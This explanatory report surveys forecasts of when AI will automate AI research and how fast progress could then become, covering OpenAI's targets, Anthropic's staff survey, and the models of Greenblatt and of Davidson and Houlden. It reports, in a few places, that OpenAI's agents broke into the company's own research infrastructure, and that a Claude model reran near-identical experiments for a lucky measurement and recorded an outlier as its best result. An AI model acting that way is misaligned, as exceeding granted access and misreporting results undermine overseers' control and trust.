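People choose targets for reasons other than how likely they are to be met, so a target can't be used as a probability estimate. A manager who thinks a team has a 30% chance of finishing by March may still set March as the deadline, because a later one would let people relax. Another manager may choose a date they are 90% sure of meeting, to avoid disappointing investors. A target can also make the outcome more likely. Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research but has given priority to self-improvement and automated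 alignment research.

A company also has some freedom to decide whether it has met its own target. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal. It defined a research intern as AI that can do clearly specified research tasks for people, including some that would take a skilled researcher days. The definition includes no success rate, so systems that often failed at such tasks could still meet it. Fortune (2026) noted that people had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Researchers were also handing over very little high-level planning. Human interns need help too, so the announcement may be fair, but the goal was modest.

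The March 2028 goal is also less than full automation. OpenAI describes an automated researcher that works "under human supervision" and makes progress on deep learning and alignment. The company could have one on schedule and still fail Greenblatt's test, because losing the supervisors could slow it down by more than 5%. A supervised researcher would also fall short of Clark's standard of research with no humans involved. So someone certain that OpenAI would reach its target could, without contradiction, give full automation by that date a low probability.

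Pachocki published his personal view on the same day as OpenAI's announcement, without giving a probability. He wrote that internal results gave him a "strong expectation" that the current speed of progress "could be sustained into recursive self-improvement". He is confident only that this could happen, and outsiders can't check the results he relies on. He also expects that doubts about monitoring (the ability to see what a model is really doing) will increasingly hold back progress. He hopes companies will slow down voluntarily until they share safety standards.

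OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 gives some idea of how much such slowdowns would matter. In July, after its agents had broken into its own research infrastructure, the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. In August it moved its Astra model into more secure research environments, and over the next week the computing power going to experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59%. Increased work on other models made up for about 85% of the loss. Because restrictions on one model mostly shifted research to others, a slowdown would probably have to cover many models to delay OpenAI's 2028 date by much.

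### Anthropic staff on replacing a junior researcher

AI companies publish system cards describing the abilities and risks of new models. In the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a survey of 18 people on the model's strengths and limitations. One thought Anthropic already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Four thought the model had a 50% chance of qualifying as one after three months of work on its scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work.

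These answers concern a much smaller step than most of the forecasts, because a company that had automated its entry-level jobs would still need its senior researchers. Anthropic also suspected that fewer people would have given such answers after a conversation to clarify the question, as had happened with its previous model. The weaknesses people reported included research taste, checking results and managing vague week-long tasks. In one case, after finishing a task to speed up some code, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeats of identical code, to get a lucky measurement. It then recorded an outlier as its new best result.

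Anthropic concluded that the survey was consistent with the model *not* being a drop-in replacement. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews AI releases, objected that the company should have asked whether the answers ruled out the model being one, and he thought they didn't. Even if the 18 respondents had been a random sample of staff, one "yes" would be compatible with anything from under 1% to about 27% of all staff agreeing. But Anthropic based its judgment mainly on daily use of the model, which didn't seem close to replacing the company's researchers, especially the senior ones.

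Anthropic also asked technical staff how much more productive the model made them than they would be without AI. Their answers varied widely and averaged roughly four times. In the autumn of 2025, according to Greenblatt, staff had put the gain from an earlier Claude model at only 20–40%. The four-times average is also well above the 1.8 times that his aggressive timeline required by March 2026. However, Greenblatt meant a gain as valuable to the company as having its engineers do their whole job 1.8 times as fast, and people's estimates of their own productivity may be much higher than the gain measured that way.

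The gain to research as a whole was smaller because experiments still need compute. Anthropic estimated that AI had less than doubled the pace of its overall progress. The company counts AI R&D as automated if AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI roughly doubled the pace of progress. In April it judged that the model met neither condition, though with somewhat less confidence than for earlier models. If Amodei was right in September that AI had begun to advance drastically faster, most of that change came after this assessment.

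### From Aschenbrenner's claim to a joint paper

In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made the well-known early claim that automated research "could probably" compress a decade of algorithmic progress into less than a year. He estimated in one of the essays, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, that better algorithms were making AI about three times as efficient each year, which would multiply its efficiency by roughly 100,000 over ten years.

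Aschenbrenner imagined the equivalent of 100 million automated researchers replacing the few hundred people at a leading company, which would multiply research effort by up to a million. His claim of a decade of progress in a year requires only a tenfold speed-up. Ten is the sixth root of a million, so the claim allows for steep diminishing returns. He expected a shortage of compute for experiments to be the most important obstacle, but thought automated researchers could use compute ten times as well by avoiding bugs and choosing better experiments.

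Aschenbrenner took seriously an objection from his friend James Bradbury, who asked why the tens of thousands of academics working on machine learning don't contribute more to progress at the leading companies if extra researchers are so valuable. Academics have far less compute than those companies, so their example suggests that researchers without compute add little. That is a problem for Aschenbrenner's argument, because his automated researchers would have to share a limited number of chips. He also thought the last parts of a researcher's job might be hard to automate and could delay the tenfold speed-up by a couple of years, to 2028.

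His dates are still close to some current forecasts, but people at AI companies have since signed much more careful statements about speed. In September 2026 Clark, Pachocki and 20 others, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed the paper by Chan and colleagues. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. The authors think such an explosion is possible and write that AI "might soon" trigger one. They expect AI to automate much more of AI R&D over the next few years, and think people should take seriously the possibility that it will automate all of it.

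The 22 authors give no probability for an intelligence explosion or for full automation. They probably chose wording that all of them could accept, so it doesn't show whether Pachocki shares Clark's 60% estimate or whether Clark has changed his mind.

The paper calculates how fast progress could become, assuming that AI has taken over all the research and that software efficiency at first doubles every 4.5 months. It uses averages of earlier estimates of the returns to research effort, which work out to an r of about 1.4. Each doubling then takes about 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today. Aschenbrenner expected to reach that speed almost as soon as automation was complete.

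The result depends heavily on r, because progress would slow if r were below 1. In two of the three areas of AI research with estimates of r, the 90% range extends below 1. The estimates may also be too high, because compute grew quickly during the years the data cover, and some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from having more chips. But most of the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, so the true value could be higher. Chan and colleagues therefore offer the 17 months as an illustration of what could happen if r stayed at its estimated level and nothing else slowed progress.

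## Ryan Greenblatt: under 30% by the end of 2028, then several years of progress in one

Ryan Greenblatt, who gave Anthropic's early-2027 prediction a 6% chance, is chief scientist at Redwood Research, where he works on AI safety and security. Between early 2025 and spring 2026, his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 fell from about 25% to about 15% and then rose to about 26%. He explained which evidence led to each change.

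| When | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Full automation | About 25% by the end of 2028, about 50% by the end of 2032 |
| August 2025 | Full automation | About 15% by the end of 2028, 45% by the end of 2032 |
| Spring 2026 | Full automation | About 26% by the end of 2028 |
| Spring 2026 | AI R&D parity | 30% by the end of 2028, median early 2031 |
| Summer 2026 | Full automation | Median around 2030 or 2031 |

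His probability for 2028 is back about where it started, but his median is now roughly two years earlier.

### From 25% to 15%

Greenblatt gave the first of these forecasts in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. He estimated when AI would be capable of automating AI R&D, whether or not any company had fully put it to use. At the time, AI could complete software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. That length had been doubling roughly every six months, and he expected it to double every two to four months over the following year because companies were training their models heavily on such tasks. He thought that once AI could handle week-long tasks, a company could, with some extra work, come close to automating a research engineer's job.

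He also expected AI companies to benefit from AI before most other businesses, and to keep more of their chips for themselves as AI labour became more valuable. He guessed that OpenAI was using about a quarter of its compute to serve customers, half for experiments and a quarter for large training runs. A company that had automated its research might instead use a fifth for running its AI workers, three-fifths for experiments and a fifth for training.

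In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), Greenblatt noted that METR's time horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024. He had thought a much bigger jump was plausible, and the release of OpenAI's o3 model might have caused a one-off gain. He now expected a doubling about every 170 days.

At that rate, AI would not complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability until about 2029. For full automation by the end of 2028 to be likely, AI would have to reach that level by about the start of 2028, which would require the horizon to double every 96 days. Greenblatt put the chance of this at roughly 25%. Even then, he thought AI would probably need more than another year to automate research engineering, and perhaps three to eighteen months after that to automate the rest of AI R&D.

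If the remaining steps had less than an even chance of being completed within 2028, this route contributed less than 12.5 percentage points to his 15%. The rest must have come from other routes, such as a large breakthrough. He also thought that full automation before 2028 would probably involve such a breakthrough.

That November, he still expected fairly modest systems by early 2027. In his Redwood Research critique of Anthropic's prediction, he forecast AI that might make research engineers about twice as fast and would usually complete tasks that take an engineer a full working day.

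### Software projects that are cheap to check

By spring 2026 he had changed his mind again, as he explained in a post for Redwood Research. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had both done better than he expected. That alone would not have changed his view much, since some models are bound to be above trend, but Opus 4.6 then beat his expectations too. He also expected companies to use far more compute for training in 2026. He had thought progress in 2026 would be a bit slower than in 2025, but now thought it would be faster.

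The other main reason was that AI had begun to complete very large software projects, provided that the results were easy and cheap to check and the work required only ideas already on the internet. The AI first writes a set of tests. It then writes code, runs the tests, fixes what fails and repeats, for a very long time if necessary. It still makes mistakes and poor decisions, but the tests expose many of them before they ruin the project. Several AIs can write tests separately, so that an error in one set does less damage.

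When a task is easy to check, a company can automatically reward a model for succeeding at it during training, and the finished model can check its own work as it goes. Greenblatt had not given enough weight to the second advantage. He now thinks AI is much better at tasks it can check itself than at tasks that only its trainers can check.

Greenblatt tried this out with software he had written to coordinate many AI agents. He chose two projects that he thought would take people three to thirty years of work. The AI did what looked like three to twelve months of useful work. One of the resulting programs came close to matching or beating a large commercial product in some respects, but had bugs and lacked some features. The other was impressive, but probably worse than the best free alternative. The code was poor, and Greenblatt had to remind the AI of its priorities and tell it to keep going,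 but he had spent only an hour or two on the initial instructions. He also cites a C compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, which Claude wrote almost entirely by itself.

He estimated that, as of 1 March 2026, AI had a 50% time horizon of a month to several years on tasks of this kind, if it could spend about as much as human workers would cost. That was around 20 times its horizon on METR's tasks, while he had expected about four times. He expected the horizon to reach years or even decades by the end of 2026. At 90% reliability he expected only hours or days, because some projects contain a part that AI handles badly.

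These figures may overstate the AI's ability. A project with good tests can be divided into many small repairs, so a large team of people who each stayed for only a few days might also finish it, though they would probably leave messy code. Research that requires someone to understand a whole problem is harder to divide. Within software, Greenblatt similarly expects AI to have more trouble with programs that depend on clever algorithms than with those made up of many separate routine parts.

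He still had good reasons to change his forecast. AI had done something he didn't think it could do yet, which suggested that it was more capable in general. The results also supported the idea that beyond some point, each doubling of the time horizon should be easier than the last, because an AI that reliably notices and repairs its mistakes can, in principle, continue indefinitely. This effect apparently became important earlier than Greenblatt had expected. AI this good at software could also speed up AI research, although he was unsure by how much.

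### Why he stayed below 30%

Greenblatt thinks that most AI research at the leading companies is hard or expensive to check. Researchers often need expensive experiments to find out whether an idea works, or judgment to design the experiment and interpret it. AI can already do well at writing a fast version of an experiment from an exact specification, building internal tools and running small tests with a cheap measure of success. Improvements to a full-size training run are harder to check, because a large run may be the only way to be sure that a change helps. If AI did only the work that is easy and cheap to check, and did it extremely well, he would expect a moderate speed-up before something else limited the company's progress.

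His own tests support this. He asked the same system to improve something in AI research that people had already optimised heavily, and it made as much progress as a strong professional would in between a few days and a bit over a week. It wasn't very good at finding ideas or choosing between them, so it mostly made small adjustments, and it wasted time waiting for experiments to finish. He also tried to automate small AI safety projects. The AI could do parts that would take a person between a day and a few weeks, but its poor judgment was the biggest obstacle. He often compensated by having it work more thoroughly, which added a lot of low-value work.

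Research taste is also improving more slowly than the ability to work independently. Greenblatt suspects that AI gets its taste mainly from pretraining, the initial training on a huge body of text, except in fields where companies also train it directly. He thinks pretraining improves two to three times more slowly than AI overall. At the current rate, he expects AI to need at least several years to use expensive resources as efficiently as the best human experts, though he says an unusually good year for pretraining could shorten this.

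This hinders full automation more than acceleration. Greenblatt believes a lot of progress comes from fairly uninteresting research, so very fast AI engineers with mediocre taste could greatly speed up progress while people supplied the ideas.

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published in April 2026, he put numbers on how much faster work would help. If researchers work L times as fast and have C times as much compute for experiments, he estimates that software progress speeds up by a factor of:

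L^0.55 × C^0.45

With four times the speed and no extra compute, software progress would be about 2.15 times as fast. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to software and the rest to larger training runs, so overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. He is unsure of the exponents. If the exponent on L were 0.3, overall progress would be about 1.3 times as fast, and if it were 0.7, about 2.1 times.

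He wrote this in response to the fourfold average in Anthropic's staff survey. He doubted that AI was as valuable to Anthropic as having its staff work 4 times as fast, and thought 1.5 times was closer. If he became convinced of the fourfold figure, he would cut his median for AI R&D parity from 5 years away to about 2.5, and his median for Automated Coder from 4 years away to about 1.3.

Greenblatt describes his forecasts as unstable. While writing up his spring numbers, he moved them towards later dates within a week, just from thinking about them more. He still prefers 26% to a round number because he suspects rounding would make his forecasts slightly worse.

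### Why subtracting his medians gives the wrong gap

Greenblatt's median for parity is early 2031. Ajeya Cotra's median for a comparable milestone was about a year earlier. Greenblatt also forecasts Top-Expert-Dominating AI, the AI Futures Project's name for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His median for that is about 3.5 years later than his median for parity, but if parity arrives before 2035, he expects the gap to be only about 1.75 years.

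Both numbers can be right, partly because either step might take a very long time. Greenblatt also thinks the steps are related, so if parity arrives early, a short wait afterwards is more likely. In an invented example that includes both effects, parity is equally likely to take 2, 5 or 10 years, and in each case there are three equally likely waits before AI surpasses the top experts.

| Years until parity | Possible further wait (years) | Total (years) |
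|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 1 or 2 | 3, 3 or 4 |
| 5 | 1, 4 or 8 | 6, 9 or 13 |
| 10 | 2, 8 or 8 | 12, 18 or 18 |

The median time until parity is 5 years, and the median of the nine totals is 9 years. These medians differ by 4 years, but the median of the nine waits after parity is only 2 years. If parity arrives after 2 years, the median wait drops to 1 year.

Greenblatt expects society to have about half as long to prepare after AI reaches parity as the three or four years between his medians would suggest. If parity came early, there would be even less time. He made the same point about later milestones in the summer of 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt*. His medians were around 2030 or 2031 for full automation and around 2033 for AI that beats all humans on the job, but if full automation happened, he would expect the second milestone to follow, probably within a year.

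The outcome he considers most likely also comes earlier than his median. In what he called his default modal timeline, the situation becomes worrying and "really, really crazy" about three years after the interview, around 2029. He put the chance of an AI takeover by 2040 at around 35% or 40%.

### Four or five years of progress in one

Dwarkesh Patel, who doubted the idea of runaway self-improvement, invited Greenblatt on to defend it. Greenblatt said his median expectation was "something like four or five years of AI progress in a single year" once AI matched the top human experts in AI R&D. GPT-4 came a little over three years before Anthropic's Mythos 5. Five years of progress in a single year would be more like going from GPT-3 to Mythos 5 in that time.

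Most of the gain would have to come from software. Greenblatt estimated that five years' worth of overall progress would require about eight years' worth of algorithmic progress. This is consistent with his April estimate that software accounts for two-thirds of progress, since five divided by two-thirds is 7.5.

Another of his estimates suggests it would take more. He thinks a model trained today with only as much compute as GPT-3 would be somewhat better than GPT-4, or about as good as the best model of three years ago. If so, better algorithms alone took more than six years to achieve what the industry as a whole achieved in a little over three. At that ratio, five years of progress would need nine or ten years of algorithmic work. He warned that GPT-3 may be too old to make a good comparison.

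By the April formula's rough estimate, researchers with fixed experiment compute would have to work about 26 times as fast to fit six years of algorithmic progress into one, and about 44 times as fast to fit eight. Greenblatt trusts the formula only for increases below about thirtyfold, and it leaves out the diminishing returns that would build up over the year. Full automation might well supply that much labour, but nobody has seen how useful the labour would be with so little compute per researcher.

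### Research that is hard to check

Greenblatt argued that companies can train AI to do research by giving it small problems that a computer can score. For example, the AI might get eight chips and have to train a language model the size of GPT-2 to a given level of performance as fast as possible. Other exercises could involve image or video models, or implementing a particular idea for a better algorithm. He expects skills learned this way to carry over fairly well to larger research projects.

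He thinks AI research suits this kind of training even better than mathematics does. A researcher trying to make training twice as fast can tell when they are halfway to that goal, while a mathematician may have no easy way to tell whether a proof is nearly finished. Improvements in AI also tend to combine well.

Patel replied that although AI had solved specific mathematical problems, it had not created anything like group theory, a new way of thinking about mathematics. He argued that AI research also needs new ways of thinking, and gave the example of scaling laws, the regular relationship between a model's performance and its size, data and compute. To discover them, an AI would have had to decide that the relationship was worth looking for, then plan a long, expensive investigation with no quick score to guide it.

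Greenblatt answered that group theory is one of the greatest achievements in mathematics, and that AI was already producing similar but small new constructions and connections. He also considered AI research much shallower than mathematics, since anyone can explain scaling laws quickly. That is weak evidence, because an idea that is easy to explain may still have been hard to find. Patel added that researchers would have used up the easy ideas by 2030. Greenblatt conceded this could be right, but expected most of the remaining work to involve complicated infrastructure and good intuition about experiments.

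They then discussed a real case, the effort to get models to reason. Many researchers were trying in 2022, but the methods that worked came later, when companies had far more compute. Patel wondered why progress hadn't been faster if intelligence was so useful. Greenblatt thought researchers could probably have gotten interesting results in mathematics even from GPT-3 by training it to reason step by step, if they had gotten the details right. Bugs and poorly chosen settings held them back, and extra compute later made those mistakes matter less.

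The example supports his claim that more labour would help, since fast researchers who introduced no bugs could have tried many more variants. But it also suggests that talented people can miss an available improvement for years because they don't know which details matter. Greenblatt says that AI most needs better intuition about such details. He thinks that AI can already do about as well as mediocre human researchers, but that mediocre researchers don't help much.

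### Dependence on human experts

Patel next objected that AI companies rely heavily on people for training data. Specialists in law, programming and many other fields write examples and design exercises that capture their judgment. He doubted that anyone could have made GPT-3.5 much better at coding in 2022 without such people, and he didn't see how automated researchers could replace them. As evidence of their value, he cited a report that Google was paying close to $2 billion for Mechanize, a company that produces this kind of training data.

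Greenblatt thought that knowing which exercises to build mattered much more than how many experts built them. AI now does much of the building too. He claimed that companies could have skipped the last two doublings of expert-written data without a huge difference in results. He also guessed that companies spend ten or twenty times as much on compute as on data.

Patel replied that oil accounts for only about 1.5% of GDP, yet the economy would stop without it. He is right that something can be important despite a small share of spending. But as Greenblatt pointed out, Patel's own argument from the price of Mechanize also uses spending as a measure of importance, and by that measure compute and staff look much more important than data.

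Greenblatt suggested an experiment that could help settle the disagreement. Mythos would build one training process with today's methods and almost no human experts, and another with 2024 methods and a great many experts. He expected the first to do quite well. Patel and a college student, Jerry Han, were already running a related comparison of algorithms and datasets from 2019 onwards, but it might not settle the question. Even if it showed that better data mattered a lot, that would support Patel only if the improvement came from the experts. Greenblatt attributes most of the improvement in pretraining data to better methods for selecting and filtering text, which automated researchers could work on without new experts.

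Beyond research, Patel doubted that an AI could learn to run a chip factory or negotiate a treaty without a lot of real-world data, just as a brilliant graduate would struggle if put in charge of talks with Iran. Greenblatt thought that a talented generalist with time to prepare and practise would do fairly well, and that training on many unfamiliar situations could teach AI to learn quickly on the job. For example, he said that in an hour AI may understand a large body of code as well as a person would in a few weeks, but not as well as someone who has worked on it for two years.

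The same problem arises when one AI develops the next, because it can easily test whether its successor writes good code but not whether the successor could run a profitable business for several years. Greenblatt replied that tests lasting a few days would provide some information, and that AI could transform the world even if it excelled only at research and development, because with better chips, factories and robots it wouldn't need to be good at politics. So AI research could still accelerate even if Patel were right about jobs like these.

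### Large training runs that fail

When Patel asked which part of AI research was hardest to check, Greenblatt named decisions about large experiments. A company gets only a few attempts at its biggest training runs and has to decide exactly what to include in each. GPT-4.5 disappointed people at OpenAI, and both men had heard rumours of other large runs that went badly. Patel believed that subtle bugs often caused these problems, and that very few people had the judgment to work out what had gone wrong.

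Greenblatt expected finding bugs to be one of the easier skills to train. A company can put a subtle bug into a training program, ask a model to find it and reward the model for the right answer. A small run is often enough to demonstrate the bug, so checking takes little compute. This seems plausible for bugs that people know how to plant. It is less clear that the skill would carry over to failures that nobody has seen before, or that appear only when thousands of chips work together.

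Companies can also avoid part of the problem by training smaller models more often. Greenblatt thinks they already do, and that this is one reason the price per token has changed so little since GPT-4. An automated company could do the same and learn faster, though each model would perform somewhat worse.

He didn't claim to have a complete answer. He said AI might struggle most with choosing which large experiments to run and which settings to use when the evidence is unclear. He expected practice on many smaller problems to be enough, but that depends on how well the skills transfer, as do his replies about research ideas and expert data. If they transfer poorly, AI could become extremely good at small experiments while people still made the most expensive decisions. Progress might then speed up without reaching four or five years of progress in one year.

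### After the debate

By the end of the conversation, Patel found a significant acceleration more plausible but was still unsure about five years of progress in one year. He thought even half that would be extraordinary.

Patel later moved much further. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he wrote that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was only a couple of years away, and possibly only months. He now expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. These timelines are shorter than the medians Greenblatt had given him in the summer. Patel cited his debates on the subject and AI's progress in fields where it can check results.

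He also cited a METR investigation from that month, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI's contribution alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Greenblatt's April formula gives almost exactly the same overall speed-up for staff who work four times as fast, and he said that in that case he would put parity about two and a half years away. Counting from November, that would move his median from early 2031 to about spring 2029.

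Greenblatt might not make that change. METR's estimate is very uncertain. METR wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. He may also have revised his formula since April. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thanks him for help with the modelling in her response to METR's report, but that doesn't show that he shares her conclusions.

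## Tom Davidson: 60% for three years of progress in one, once research is automated

Greenblatt's four or five years of progress in one is a single best guess. Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, has tried to calculate how likely different speeds are. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, August 2025), he and Tom Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that, once AI can do all of AI R&D, better software alone will fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one. They put the chance of more than ten years in one at about 20%.

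Both probabilities are for what happens after AI has automated the research. A year of progress means a year of AI progress at the recent pace, from chips as well as software. Three years is about the time from GPT-2 to ChatGPT, or from ChatGPT to OpenAI's o3. Davidson and Houlden assume that the company's compute stays fixed, which makes the estimate cautious, because a company would probably keep adding chips. But they also assume no delays to understand the work, make it safe or check that it is legal.

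The rounded figures come from a simulation with these results:

| Amount of AI progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least three years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least ten years' worth | 18% | 12% |

In roughly 70% of the simulations that fitted three years of progress into one year, that progress took four months or less. Davidson and Houlden warn readers to take at most one significant figure seriously.

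### When research speeds itself up

The simulation builds on a March 2025 report that Davidson and Daniel Eth wrote for Forethought. In their simplest example of the feedback loop, one AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, AI runs twice as efficiently, so the same chips can run two researchers. The pace of progress then depends on how many papers each further doubling takes.

| Outcome | Papers needed for each doubling | Months each doubling takes | r |
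|---|---|---|---|
| Progress fades | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 | 0.63 |
| Progress stays steady | 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 | 1 |
| Progress accelerates | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | 1.7 |

If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, the workforce can't grow fast enough to keep up. If it takes only one and a half times as many, the doublings come faster and faster, and in theory efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. Physical limits would slow progress before then.

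The returns to research effort, r, are the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. In this simple case, r determines how the doublings change:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(1/r − 1)

When r is 1, the exponent is zero and every doubling takes equally long. Each doubling takes longer than the last if r is below 1, and less time if r is above 1.

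Progress could be very fast for a while even with r below 1. Suppose software takes a month to double when AI takes over and r is 0.7. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes about 30 times better in a bit under a year. Eth and Davidson think that may be roughly what the best AI systems now gain each year from software and hardware together. If r were 3, the next four doublings would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

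### The equation behind the 60%

Davidson and Houlden use a fuller version that includes experiments:

dS/dt = a × (L^α × C^(1−α))^λ × S^(1−β)

Here S is the level of software, L is research labour and C is compute for experiments. The exponent α is the weight of labour relative to compute. λ is below 1 because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The constant a sets the starting pace.

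Once AI does all the research, L grows in proportion to S while C stays fixed. It follows that:

r = α × λ / β

Their middle values are 0.5 for α, 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β, so r is 1.2. Each doubling then takes 2^(αλ × (1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. Because α × λ is only 0.3, the pace changes much more gradually than in the example with the papers. Each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last if r is 0.6, about 3% less time if r is 1.2, and about 11% less if r is 2.4.

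S covers both cheaper and more capable AI. Davidson and Houlden count any improvement as a doubling of S if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would. This makes the model simple, but they have to guess how many extra copies a smarter AI is worth.

That guess has a large effect on r. They start from Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition, where training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for every doubling in the number of researchers. They then adjust that estimate for ways automated research would differ.

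| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after their initial training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't look for new ideas that work only on ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Developers use up some of the improvements before full automation | 1.2 |

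Without the two upward adjustments, the two corrections for fixed hardware would lower r from 1.4 to about 0.6. The case for r above 1 therefore depends heavily on gains that the original data didn't measure. The adjustment for capability combines small machine learning experiments, which suggest multiplying by 1.7, with studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. Neither comes close to measuring how useful superhuman researchers would be.

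*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) uses separate parameters for two effects of better technology, which lets each chip do more AI research and also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. That seems a better way to set up the problem, though someone still has to find values for both parameters.

The last adjustment assumes that automation arrives around 2030. If it came earlier, developers would have used up fewer of the possible improvements, and r would be higher. Eth and Davidson concluded that early automation makes an explosion more likely. This wouldn't apply if automation came early because software had already improved unusually fast.

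### The initial jump in speed

Full automation could add a little research labour or a great deal, because a company might replace each researcher with one slightly better AI or with a million much better ones. For this model, Forethought therefore assumes that ASARA replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times as much research labour.

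Software progress would speed up by much less than that. In the model, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast (30^0.3), and having them think 30 times as fast makes it 5.5 times as fast (30^0.5). Faster thinking helps more because a faster researcher doesn't duplicate anyone's work. Together, the two changes make software progress about 15 times as fast.

Davidson and Houlden compared this figure with several others. Five AI researchers, asked how much ASARA would speed up AI progress overall, gave answers from 2 to 20 times, averaging about 5. If software supplies half of all progress, that average implies that software would improve 10 times as fast. When the same researchers considered separate sources of speed, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, their answers implied 28 times. Interviews for AI 2027, in which researchers estimated how much they would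 slow down with a tenth of their compute, led to a figure of 21.

Davidson and Houlden chose a range from 2 to 32, with a median of 8. They went lower than most of these figures partly because weaker AI will already have found some of the easy improvements. This adjustment is sensible, but nearly all the figures come from a handful of people imagining a workforce that nobody has yet observed.

### How far software could improve

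Even if r starts above 1, progress must eventually slow because software can only become so efficient. No software could make a pocket calculator think like a top scientist, for example. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold each year, so a millionfold gain in software efficiency would amount to six years of progress at that pace. Davidson and Houlden estimate that software will have room for 6 to 16 years' worth of such progress when ASARA arrives.

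They first compare AI training with human learning. By one estimate, a person's brain performs about 10^24 operations in a lifetime of learning. If training ASARA takes 10^28 operations, human learning is about 10,000 times as efficient. They put the gap anywhere from a hundredfold to a millionfold because both numbers are uncertain.

They then estimate how far AI could go beyond the brain. The largest potential gain they identify comes from giving a learner more experience. The brain has perhaps 10^14 connections but, at one piece of data per second, takes in only about 10^9 pieces in 30 years. According to the Chinchilla study of language models, a model should train on about 20 tokens for each adjustable parameter. If brains followed the same rule, a much smaller brain with much more experience could do as well with 10 to 100,000 times less computation. AI might also learn from better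 teaching material, use learning methods that biology can't, and share its thoughts directly with other copies instead of putting them into words.

Multiplying these gains together gives a range of 10^4 to 10^14. Davidson and Houlden thought the top figure was extreme and suspected they had counted some gains twice, so they lowered it to 10^10. In the model, r falls by the same amount with every doubling of software and reaches zero at the limit.

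James Tillman, a research fellow at Forethought, doubts the part based on Chinchilla. As he and Davidson discussed in Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), the Chinchilla rule implies that an ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years. That conclusion makes it hard to be confident in this rule about language models. However, dropping this gain would only change the range from 6–16 years to about 5–15, because Davidson and Houlden had already reduced the upper end so much.

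### From guessed ranges to 60%

A computer draws a random value for each of four inputs: the initial speed-up, r, the distance to the limit, and α × λ. It calculates how software would improve with those values, then repeats the process many times. The 57% is the share of runs in which at least three years of progress happen in one year.

For the initial speed-up, each doubling within the range is equally likely, so a value between 2 and 4 is as likely as one between 16 and 32. Davidson and Houlden treat r the same way, between 0.4 and 3.6, so it has about a 58% chance of starting above 1. This is a different measure from the 57% in the results, because an r above 1 is neither necessary nor sufficient for three years of progress in one.

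Suppose r stays at 1, so that software keeps improving at its initial speed. The model assumes that software and compute each supplied half of recent progress, so with compute fixed, making three years of progress in one year requires software to improve six times as fast as before. Under the range from 2 to 32, the chance of an initial speed-up of six or more is about 60%. A smaller initial speed-up may be enough if r is above 1, and even a larger one may fall short if r is below 1.

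If Greenblatt is right that software supplies two-thirds of progress, software progress would need to be only 4.5 times as fast. Under the same range, the chance of that is about 71%.

With every input at its median, the equations give roughly four years of progress in the first year. Software starts at 8 times its old pace, speeds up to a little over 10 times, and then slows as r drops below 1. Holding r at 1 throughout would also give four years. So in this case nearly all of the gain comes from the initial jump, and someone who doubts that AI progress would feed on itself could still accept a probability close to 60%.

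Ten years of progress in one, unlike three, normally requires both a distant limit on software progress and an r that stays high for a long time. The limit is more than ten years' progress away in 60% of draws, and r starts above 1 in about 58%, so both hold in about 35%. The model's probability is lower, at 18%, mainly because r starts falling long before software reaches the limit.

Davidson and Houlden also tried a version in which AI speeds up research gradually over five years before full automation. The probability of three years of progress in one barely changed, from 60% to 59%, but the probability of ten years in one rose from 20% to 32%. This version starts earlier, so they gave it a higher r and a more distant limit. They say their overall conclusion still holds, but the ten-year estimate is much less stable than the three-year one.

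### Newer estimates of r

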